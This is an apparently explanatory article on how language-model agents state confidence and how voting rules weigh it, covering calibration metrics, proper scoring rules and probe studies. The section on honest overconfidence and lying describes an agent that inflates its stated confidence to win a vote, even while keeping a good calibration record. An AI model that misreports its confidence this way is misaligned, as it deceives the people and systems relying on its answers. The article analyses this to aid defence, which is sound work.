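# Sharing confidence between language-model agents, and how overconfident agents exploit it

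## What calibration means and why agents tell each other how sure they are

A language-model agent is a language model that answers questions or carries out tasks and can exchange messages with other models. Developers often put one question to several agents and combine the answers, since the agents do not all make the same mistakes. Some of these systems also ask each agent for a stated confidence, a number or phrase for how likely its answer is to be right, and give more weight to answers with higher confidence. This helps only if those answers are right more often. Language models tend to overstate their confidence, and one agent that is wrong but very confident can then determine the combined answer.

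Suppose a user asks three agents whether 1,001 is prime. Two say yes, based on a general impression. The third divides 1,001 by 7, gets 143 and says no. A majority vote returns the wrong answer because it gives all three replies equal weight, even though only the third agent did the division. To put invented numbers on this, suppose the third agent is right 95% of the time when it works a question through, and the others are right 60% of the time when they go by impression. Assume also that the three err independently and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. These three replies then have probability 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 if 1,001 is not prime, and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 if it is. The minority answer is therefore right with probability 0.152/0.170, or about 89%.

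*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, for yes/no questions and independent errors, the voting rule with the fewest errors multiplies each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's accuracy. The dissenter's vote then weighs 2.94, and the other two votes together weigh 0.81. But nobody knows an agent's accuracy on a new question, so its stated confidence serves as a substitute.

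In a majority vote, each agent answers alone and a program picks the most common answer. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, lists this as one of the three methods that most systems use. The others are a judge, where one agent decides, and consensus, where the agents talk until nobody objects. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that if agents answer independently and the right answer is the single most likely one, the chance that the vote finds it approaches 1 as the group grows, even if each agent gives that answer less than half the time. By the same reasoning, if a wrong answer is the most likely one, a larger group is more likely to choose it.

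In multi-agent debate, as described in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), each agent first answers alone, then reads the other agents' answers and revises its own for a set number of rounds. Typically a majority vote over the last round's answers decides. Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven benchmarks. With the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72%, two rounds of debate 74%, and a plain vote with no debate 77%. Nearly all of the vote's lead came from one set of arithmetic problems, where it scored 99% and debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both methods averaged 73%, so debate did little harm there but used more computation than the vote without improving accuracy.

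*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that treats each answer it reads as one more observation. Suppose the agent holds belief p in the right answer, based on S earlier observations, and then reads N answers from agents just like itself. On average pN of them are right, so its new belief is on average (pS + pN)/(S + N), which is still p. A single debate can move the agent towards the truth or away from it, but the average stays the same. Sharing confidence could change this by giving right answers more weight than wrong ones, so that belief in the right answer rises from round to round. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues argue for confidence figures on this ground, and also cite studies in which people decide better together when they can tell each other how sure they are. If wrong answers get more weight, though, belief in the right answer falls.

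### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write this condition as Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every confidence level p that the agent uses, where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so one wrong answer at 80% is not evidence of bad calibration. A calibrated agent will get about one in five of those answers wrong. An agent is overconfident if its stated confidence is higher than its accuracy, as when it gives 100 answers with 95% confidence and only 70 are right.

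Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of how high or low that confidence is overall. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

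An agent can be well calibrated and still have a low AUROC, or the reverse. Suppose agents A and B each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Agent A states 0.70 every time. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its figures don't show which 30 answers are wrong. Agent B states 0.99 on its 70 right answers and 0.90 on its 30 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, but it is poorly calibrated, because none of its answers at 0.90 are right. Agent B is more useful to anyone who has its record, because they can read 0.90 as "wrong" and identify every error. No correction can do this for agent A. Agent B is dangerous to a group without the record, because its wrong answers at 0.90 outweigh agent A's right ones at 0.70.

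Milder versions of both occur in real models. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that the confidence of several open models, including Qwen3 and Gemma-3, separated right from wrong answers well but was far from their actual accuracy. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for accurate confidence and saw something closer to agent A. The training improved calibration but not AUROC. The trained model was 39.1% less accurate on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

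The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers n_b in bin b:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

An agent might give 60 answers at 0.95 confidence and get 42 right, then give 40 answers at 0.65 and get 24 right. Its accuracy is 0.70 in the upper bin and 0.60 in the lower, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.25 and 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17, which means the agent's stated confidence is 17 percentage points away from its accuracy on average.

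An agent can have a low ECE even if its confidence figures carry very little information about which answers are right. Replacing this agent's 0.95 with 0.70 and its 0.65 with 0.60 reduces ECE on these 100 answers to zero, but AUROC (counting ties as half) stays at 0.55 because the order of the answers doesn't change. *CALIBER* (2026) gives the extreme case of a model that states its average accuracy on every question, and so appears well calibrated without any indication of where it fails. ECE also depends on how answers are grouped into bins. An agent that overstates its confidence by 0.1 on half its answers and understates it by 0.1 on the other half has an ECE of 0.10 if the two halves fall in separate bins, and of zero if they share one. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can even change which of two methods scores better.

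### Scores that make honesty the best policy

ECE measures calibration over a set of answers after the fact. Training or rewarding an agent to state accurate confidences requires a score for each answer, and the obvious scores encourage overconfidence. Suppose an agent earns c points when it is right and 1 − c points when it is wrong, where c is its stated confidence. If it believes its answer has a 0.7 probability of being right, its expected score is 0.7c + 0.3(1 − c) = 0.3 + 0.4c. This increases with c, so the agent maximizes its expected score by claiming certainty.

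In 1950 Brier looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play" (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Statisticians now call a score a proper scoring rule if a forecaster gets the highest expected score by stating the probability it believes. The rule is strictly proper if no other report does equally well (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*).

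The logarithmic score is strictly proper, and the proof takes two lines. It gives log c for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one. An agent whose answer is right with probability q therefore expects

q log c + (1 − q) log(1 − c).

The derivative with respect to c is q/c − (1 − q)/(1 − c), which is zero when q(1 − c) = c(1 − q), and so only at c = q. The second derivative, −q/c² − (1 − q)/(1 − c)², is negative for every c between 0 and 1, so c = q is the maximum. With q = 0.7 and natural logarithms, the average reward is −0.61 for a report of 0.70, −0.93 for 0.95 and −1.39 for 0.99, so the penalty for exaggerating grows as the report approaches certainty. Zhu and colleagues use a reward of this form to train their debaters.

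The other common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower is better. The score splits into a part for miscalibration, a part for how well the agent's stated confidence separates easy questions from hard ones, and a part that depends only on overall accuracy. The agent with an ECE of 0.17 has an average Brier score of 0.2605. Miscalibration adds 0.0385 to that score, while separating easy questions from hard ones lowers it by only 0.0024. Correcting the miscalibration would remove the 0.0385, but the agent would still be poor at telling which of its answers are right.

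All of these scores can only be computed once the right answer is known, so they work in training and on past questions, but not when a group is deciding a new one.

### A formula that weighs votes and agents that read figures

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) notes that some methods let the other agents weigh a claim by its confidence, while others leave the weighing to an aggregator, a component that combines the answers.

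When an aggregator combines the answers, the agents may never see each other's confidence figures. In a confidence-weighted vote, each agent's vote gets a weight computed from its confidence, and the answer with the largest total weight wins. Tillmann's review describes an experiment in which weighting votes by confidence figures adjusted for the models' general overconfidence did slightly better than weighting by the raw figures or taking a plain vote. Whatever the weights, anyone can work out in advance how a report of 0.95 will affect the vote.

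When agents read each other's confidence scores directly, nobody can work out a score's effect in advance, because it depends on the model reading it. The prompt in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) tells each debater to pay special attention to the other debaters' scores and to look harder at answers with low ones. Zhu and colleagues have each agent send its answer with a whole-number confidence score from 0 to 10, and the others read both before they revise. A reader may ignore the score or give way to it too easily. Zhu and colleagues do not expect models to use the scores well unaided, so they train their agents to do it.

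When agents read each other's confidence, one agent's figure can also count several times. An agent that defers to a confident peer supports that peer's answer in the next round and in the final vote. Lin and colleagues observe that an agent that accepts a confident claim inherits the uncertainty behind it, often without knowing where the claim came from. Three matching votes may therefore all come from one agent's guess.

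### Honest overconfidence and lying

An agent can report too high a confidence for two reasons. It may sincerely overestimate its accuracy, for example by reporting its own estimate of 0.95 when such answers are right 70% of the time. Or it may lie, for example by reporting 0.95 to win the vote when its own estimate is 0.70. For a language model, "its own estimate" can only mean something like the figure it would give if nothing depended on the group's decision, which is not always easy to determine. The distinction still matters because the two faults call for different remedies.

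The other agents cannot tell whether an agent overstates its confidence through error or malice, since the message is the same. Either can lead to capture, in which the group adopts one agent's answer because of its stated confidence, even though the others would have chosen differently. Research on distributed systems calls both kinds of agent Byzantine, meaning that they may behave arbitrarily without the others knowing which agents they are.

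An agent that is honestly overconfident tends to be so consistently, which lets the group use its past answers to correct its stated confidence. If its answers at 0.95 have been right 70% of the time, the group can treat its next 0.95 as 0.70, provided the new questions resemble the old ones. Further training with a proper scoring rule can also make the agent's own estimates more accurate. However, a proper scoring rule discourages lying only if the agent is trying to maximize its score. An agent that gains more from having its answer adopted than it loses in score will still exaggerate.

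An agent can also lie while keeping a good calibration record. For example, it could give 100 answers at 0.70 confidence, get 70 of them right, and then state 0.99 for a wrong answer on the one question whose outcome it is trying to control. Its ECE over all 101 answers would still be below 0.01.

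## How a model produces a confidence figure and how accurate the figures are

Developers can get a confidence figure for a model's answer in four ways. They can ask the model to write one, read the probability it gave to the words of its answer, ask the same question several times and count how often the answer recurs, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activations. These methods need different kinds of access to the model. Agents that exchange only text usually get the written figure, which is the easiest for the sending agent to alter and often the least informative.

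### Where the figure comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask for one. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask models to answer each multiple-choice question with a letter and a probability from 0 to 100. Anyone who can send the model a prompt can do this. The model generates the number one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, like the rest of its reply, and the number need not match any internal estimate.

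The wording of a request for confidence can greatly change the figure a model gives. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) wrote eleven versions of a request for confidence. In some they told the model to assume it was probably wrong, and in others they told it to trust its reasoning. They tuned the versions so that the figures ranged from about 10–20% to nearly 100%. Whoever writes an agent's instructions can therefore raise its stated confidence without making its answers better.

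An agent may also express its confidence in a phrase such as "almost certainly", which the reader has to turn into a number. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had a second model score how decisive a passage sounds and checked its scores against human ratings.

Before producing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it gave to the letter it chose can serve as a confidence figure. For open questions, a developer can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and compute P(Yes)/(P(Yes) + P(No)) from the probabilities of the two replies. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) uses this measure, called P(True). Both methods need access to token probabilities,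 which many commercial services do not return. The software running the model computes these figures, so an agent can't simply write the number it wants. However, the operator of that software can still report a different number, and a receiver without access to the same model can't check it.

Token probabilities are harder to interpret in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The working has usually settled the answer before the model reaches the answer token, so the token's probability partly reflects the text just before it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that in non-reasoning models, token probability separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, but it did not do so consistently in reasoning models.

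Agreement between repeated samples needs only the model's text output. A developer asks the same question, say, ten times with some randomness in the output, and uses the share of matching answers as the confidence figure. This takes ten times as much computation. Resampling individual steps in a long chain of reasoning can take far more. Gani and colleagues draw ten continuations at each of up to 20 steps, or as many as 200 for one answer. A receiver that can query the sender's model can run the samples itself, so the sender can't alter the count. But agreement measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

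A classifier trained on a model's internal activations, usually called a probe, needs the most access because it requires the model's weights. Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. The developer records them for questions with known answers and fits a simple function that uses them to predict whether the model will be right. The agent does not write the probe's output, but the receiver again has to trust whoever runs the probe.

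Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, compared these methods on Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B, which answered 57% of 1,000 trivia questions correctly. The written figure had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance. A measure based on the probabilities of the first answer token reached 0.701, and a probe on the last layer reached 0.805. Cacioli also reports 0.999 for ten repeated samples, but his explanation of that figure depends on how many of the ten were correct. Nobody has an answer key for a new question, so agreement alone would score lower.

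The methods can also give different results for the same text. Gani and colleagues compared how decisive a reasoning trace sounded with several estimates of the model's internal confidence. Across whole traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with an estimate from token probabilities and 0.10 with agreement between samples. A single method can also be more reliable for one agent in a group than for another. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) used token probabilities to detect serious reasoning failures in a debate between an agent that builds an argument and one that audits it. The AUROC was 0.804 for the builder and 0.634 for the auditor.

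### Stated figures crowd near the top of the scale

Small open models give high confidence figures for almost everything. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question in a mathematics training set from three reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the figures for wrong answers were also concentrated near the top of the scale. Without any calibration training, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 34 percentage points on mathematics benchmarks, where it got 59% right, and 47 points on general reasoning and factual questions, where it got 45% right. If nearly all of this error is overstatement, its average confidence was slightly above 90% on both sets, despite a 14-point difference in accuracy. Gemma 3 4B gave close to the maximum confidence on 97.7% of Cacioli's trivia questions.

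The figures are hard to use even as a filter when many answers share the highest confidence. Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured P(True) for Qwen3-8B on trivia questions and found so many such ties that even the strictest cut-off that accepted any answers accepted about 24% of the wrong ones. They attribute part of the overconfidence to suggestibility, a model's tendency to accept a claim it knows little about because the claim is in its prompt. A model that has never heard of a certain person might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

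Their correction has the model generate rival answers, rate each one separately, and divide the original figure by the total if the total exceeds 1. In the birth-year example the corrected figure is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, and more rivals at similar levels would lower it further. They then average the corrected figure with the agreement between repeated samples. On two sets of short factual questions, the combination lowered ECE by an average of 0.077 and 0.092 compared with the best existing method. With ten calls to the model, it also did better than 100 repeated samples without the correction.

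Longer reasoning can make a model more confident in its mistakes. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every reasoning setting. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals average confidence. From the lowest to the highest setting, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Anthropic's Claude.

Results for OpenAI's GPT-5 in *ConfidenceBench* seem to contradict this, but both findings can be true. The model's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. The Brier score also improves when extra reasoning turns a wrong answer into a right one, and *Reasoning about Uncertainty* looked at questions where that never happened. An agent that reasons for longer may therefore be right more often and also more confident when it is wrong.

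Reasoning training can also make an agent's wording less decisive without lowering its internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared two instruction-tuned models with versions fine-tuned on long reasoning traces. On graduate-level science questions, the fine-tuned versions wrote more hesitations and self-corrections, and the decisiveness of the text fell from 0.80 to 0.46 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.96 to 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B. An estimate of internal confidence based on hidden states rose slightly for both models. An agent that reads a peer's full reasoning could therefore mistake a writing habit for real doubt.

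*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* suggests another reason why stated figures are a poor guide. It found that a model's stated confidence predicted whether the model would decline to answer, even after controlling for token probability. A stated figure may therefore reflect how firmly a model has committed to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right, which is what a group of agents needs to know.

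### What frontier models show

Most of the largest models do much better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words in well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A model that guesses at random and reports 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875 on such questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst at 0.367. Nearly all of its confidence figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

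Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, which departs from the older pattern, but the test may make the good models look somewhat better than they are. A quarter of the questions are unanswerable by design, and a model that recognizes them can report 25% confidence and score reasonably well. Recognizing which of its answers to ordinary hard questions are wrong is harder, and a group of agents needs that ability more often.

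Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested later models on a 34-question quiz about charts and tables. Each question had three variants, so every model gave 102 answers. The last column shows average stated confidence minus accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average stated confidence (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 97.1 | 89.3 | −7.8 |
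| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.1 | 97.9 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 96.1 | 89.9 | −6.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 95.1 | 93.6 | −1.5 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 94.1 | 88.7 | −5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 84.3 | 97.8 | +13.5 |

Four of the six models understated their accuracy on average. But the quiz was easy for most of them, and a model that is right 97% of the time has little room to be overconfident. Sánchez also gave flagship models from six companies 41 harder questions about a folder of financial documents. When he added irrelevant documents to the folder, accuracy fell by between 4 and 18 points, depending on the model. He reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The study has a single author, from a company that works on auditing such systems, and his own review found that some of the study's conclusions depended on how the program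 graded answers. Still, this test resembles agents doing research for each other more closely than a multiple-choice test does.

Frontier models have some ability to predict their own success on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They excluded 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. The AUROC of its forecasts was 0.714. The model had already left out everything it rated below 50%, which probably made the remaining conjectures harder to rank.

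### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the model

If a probe can predict a model's errors much better than the model's own confidence figures do, the model's activations contain information about those errors that does not reach its text. Miao and Ungar tried to find out why by testing Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and questions that invite common misconceptions.

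They first had each model answer every question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression that penalizes large weights) to predict that share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, the prediction correlated at 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy. Next they gave the model a different prompt that asked how confident it was that it could solve the problem and told it not to solve it. They fitted a second regression to predict the stated figure. On held-out questions, the first regression explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

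Each regression defines a direction in the space of activations, and moving the activations along it raises the predicted value. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the accuracy direction and the confidence direction stayed below 0.04 at every layer. A change in the activations that makes the model state a higher figure therefore barely affects the accuracy probe's prediction.

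Miao and Ungar tested whether the confidence direction controls the stated figure. They computed the average difference between activations at high and low stated confidence, then added multiples of this vector while the model was writing its rating. On mathematics questions, adding the vector raised Mistral-7B's average stated confidence from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%.

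Two regressions with perpendicular weights can still use overlapping information, so the researchers also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. These sets were about as far apart as random ones. When the researchers removed the ten accuracy directions from the activations, the confidence probe kept 96–99% of its predictive power. When they removed the ten confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72–96%. The separation was incomplete, as the strongest correlation between combinations from the two sets was 0.40 at one layer and mostly 0.23 to 0.36 at the other layers.

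The prompt also mattered. Miao and Ungar used another method to find the directions, the difference between average activations, and measured a similarity of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. The similarity fell as low as −0.63 when one prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem. They call this reasoning contamination and suggest that signs of effort get read as signs of confidence. But their combined prompt asked for the rating before the solution. Agents in a debate generally state their confidence along with an answer they have already worked out, so the effect may be different there.

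Miao and Ungar used the result to correct the figures. For each question, their system takes the probe's estimate of accuracy and adds enough of the confidence vector to make the model state that estimate. On mathematics questions, this lowered ECE from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. These results use the average of 50 confidence ratings per question, and the method requires access to the model's weights.

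The researchers conclude that models state their confidence badly because they fail to read out knowledge they already have, but the evidence supports a narrower claim. The probe learned to interpret the activations from thousands of answers that the researchers had already marked, and the model has no such record of its own. The probe also predicts how often the model will solve a question, not whether a particular answer is correct. All three models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models are likely to have, so the separation might not hold in larger ones. Cacioli's result for Gemma 3 4B, where a probe did far better than the written figure, supports the basic point in a fourth family of small models.

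### Training one model to state better figures

Several groups have tried to close this gap by training single models. In a preregistered study, Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. He set each question's confidence target by the number of correct answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer together with that target, using only the 1,107 questions where that answer was right to avoid teaching it wrong answers.

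The registered experiment failed. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. Cacioli had kept only questions the model usually got right, which removed nearly every example with a low confidence target, so the model learned to output 95% every time.

Cacioli then put back the other 893 questions and trained again, a change he had not registered. AUROC rose to 0.774. In a control run with the same targets shuffled between questions it was 0.501, so the gain came from the targets and not from fine-tuning itself. But the model now gave almost no figures other than 5% and 95%. Its answers at 95% were right 77% of the time and those at 5% were right 22% of the time, errors of 18 and 17 points. Accuracy on trivia was again about 7.5 points lower than before training. This result comes from one model and one training run, and Cacioli says it needs replication.

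Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Confidence Alignment*, trained models to match their written confidence figure to the probability of their answer token. They made pairs of replies that differed only in the number and trained the model to prefer the one with the token probability. The average gap between the two figures narrowed from 9.9 to 5.0 points for Gemma-2-9B, but widened from 23.0 to 48.9 for Mistral-7B and from 38.7 to 44.0 for Llama-3.2-3B. Gemma's figures were already mostly between 90% and 100%, so it may only have learned to give high numbers more consistently. Mistral's accuracy on one set of questions also dropped from 33% to 21%. At best, this training makes the written figure as accurate as the token probability, which may itself be miscalibrated.

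Reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule avoids that limit because it rewards confidence that matches actual correctness. However, the model learns only from the figures it produces. Wang and colleagues show that the push towards any one figure is proportional to the probability that the model already gives to it. Suppose a model's answers to some type of question are right 30% of the time, and it states 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.30 in the other 1%. Under a Brier reward, 0.30 is the best possible report, and its expected reward is 0.4225 higher than that of 0.95. But the gradient that favours 0.30 is only 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.4225, or about 0.004. If the model chose each figure half the time, the gradient would be 0.106, about 25 times larger. A model that starts out overconfident is therefore slow to learn to state lower figures.

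Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on a wide range of confidence figures before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set the target for each answer halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own correctness (1 or 0). If a model solves a question 60% of the time, a correct answer gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3, so the average target is still 0.6. They train on equal numbers of answers for each target value, so that low figures are as common as high ones. To avoid Cacioli's problem of teaching wrong answers, they train on the reasoning of correct answers only, but on the confidence figures of all answers.

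They tested this with five reinforcement learning methods on Qwen3-8B. On mathematics, the subject of the training, ECE fell from 12–28 points with reinforcement learning alone to 9–19. On general reasoning and factual questions, it fell from 24–48 points to 17–19. AUROC improved for every method in both settings, although on the general questions it only rose from 0.62–0.70 to 0.63–0.74. Even with the best of these methods, the model's figures were still about 17 points off on average on questions unlike those it trained on, which cooperating agents will often face.

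### Why 0.9 from one model is not 0.9 from another

Let f(c) be the share of an agent's answers that are right when it states confidence c. For a calibrated agent, f(c) = c. Every model has its own f, which depends on its training, its prompt, how long it reasons and the kind of question. A stated confidence of 0.9 may correspond to 95% accuracy for one agent and 60% for another.

A good AUROC does not show that an agent's confidence figures are at the right level, because AUROC stays the same if the agent squares every figure or squeezes them all, in the same order, into the range from 0.90 to 0.99. The level matters in a vote across different models, because the vote compares one model's figures directly with another's.

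Suppose two models are each right on 70% of questions, independently of each other. Model P states a confidence of 0.98 when it is right and 0.94 when it is wrong, while model Q states 0.85 when it is right and 0.60 when it is wrong. Each model has an AUROC of 1, because its figures perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A group that follows whichever model states the higher figure always follows P, whose lowest figure is above Q's highest, so the group is right 70% of the time. Someone who knew both scales could tell when each model was right, and so could find the right answer whenever at least one model had it, which is 91% of the time. Pooling both models' answers gives an AUROC of only 0.75, because P's wrong answers rank above Q's right ones.

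Sánchez's quiz shows the same problem in real models. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally accurate, but GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence was 8.6 points higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 12.8 points less accurate than Fable 5, but its average stated confidence was 8.5 points higher. If these averages held on a question where Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable 5 disagreed, a vote weighted by stated confidence would favour Gemini 3.1 Pro, the less accurate model. They might not hold exactly, since models tend to disagree on harder-than-average questions.

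Copies of a single model avoid part of this problem. They share the same f, so a higher figure from one copy generally indicates a better answer than a lower figure from another. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes, which is a reason to use different models. A group of different models needs a way to put their figures on one scale, such as a record of how accurate each model's past figures were.

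## Voting rules that weight each answer by its stated confidence

A voting rule takes the agents' answers and stated confidences and returns one answer for the group. Researchers have mainly used four such rules, which can return different answers from the same inputs even if no agent exaggerates its confidence.

Suppose four calibrated agents answer a yes/no question. One says yes with 0.95 confidence, another says yes with 0.50, which is a guess, and the other two say no with 0.75. A majority vote ends in a tie. In the table, c_i is the stated confidence of agent i, and the sums run over the n_y agents that gave answer y.

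| Rule | Score of answer y | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surest agent | largest c_i | 0.95 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Summed confidence | Σ c_i | 1.45 | 1.50 | No |
| Sum of rescaled confidence | Σ f(c_i) | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | Yes |
| Highest average | (1/n_y) Σ c_i | 0.725 | 0.75 | No |

The function f converts each stated confidence into a weight before the weights are added. The version used here comes from *RECONCILE* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) and converts 0.95 to 0.8, 0.75 to 0.3 and 0.50 to 0.1.

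The most confident agent's answer wins under the first rule, no matter how many agents disagree. When the rule adds up confidences, the number of supporters also matters. The guessing agent adds 0.50 to the total for yes, more than half of what the most confident agent adds, even though a guess carries no information.

On a yes/no question, adding up raw confidences is close to taking a majority vote. An agent that gives its own answer less than a 50% chance should switch to the other one, so its confidence should be at least 0.5. In a group of three, two agents that agree then have a total of at least 1.0, which the third can match but not exceed, so the sum cannot overturn the majority. With rescaled confidences, one agent can outvote two, because an agent at 0.95 gets a weight of 0.8 while two opponents at 0.75 get a combined 0.6.

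The average confidence ignores how many agents support an answer, so one agent at 0.76 beats six at 0.75. An answer can even lose because an extra agent supports it. Without the guessing agent, yes would average 0.95 and win. That agent's vote for yes lowers the average to 0.725, so the group answers no.

For open questions, a voting rule also needs a way to tell whether two answers are the same. *MARGIN* (2026), which adds up confidences after correcting each model's figures, includes experiments with groups of models that write code. It counts two programs as the same answer only if their text is identical apart from line endings and blank lines at the start and end. Two programs that work equally well but use different variable names therefore split the vote. If no two answers match, each has one supporter, and all four rules choose the most confident agent's answer unless rescaling creates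 a tie.

### The best weights for independent voters

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied how people with the same goal but different abilities should choose between two options. The best rule multiplies each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's accuracy, as in the earlier example of whether 1,001 is prime. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, derived the same weight for independent voters and two options that are equally likely beforehand to be correct.

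The proof compares how probable the observed votes are under each answer. Suppose agent i is right with probability p_i, whichever answer is true. If the true answer is yes, the probability of the votes is the product of p_i for every agent that said yes and 1 − p_i for every agent that said no. If the true answer is no, p_i and 1 − p_i change places. Dividing the first probability by the second and taking the logarithm gives

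log [Pr(votes | yes) / Pr(votes | no)] = Σ_yes log(p_i/(1 − p_i)) − Σ_no log(p_i/(1 − p_i)).

"Yes" is more likely to be right if its supporters have more total weight than its opponents.

In the example, the agent at 0.95 has a weight of 2.94, the two agents at 0.75 have 1.10 each, and the guessing agent has 0. Yes wins by 2.94 to 2.20 and is right with probability 19/28, or 68%. The surest-agent rule and the rescaled sum also gave the better answer here, but that depends on the stated confidences. If the surest agent had stated 0.85, its weight would have been 1.73 and the better answer would have been no, but the surest-agent rule would still have returned yes.

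These weights rise steeply near certainty. An agent that is right 99% of the time gets a weight of 4.60, and one that is right 99.9% of the time gets 6.91. Mistakes about p therefore matter most at the top of the scale. An agent that states 0.99 but is right 75% of the time gets more than four times the weight it should have. A later section covers how this affects a group. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) points out that Nitzan and Paroush's result does not cover the case where accuracies are only estimates, as stated confidences are.

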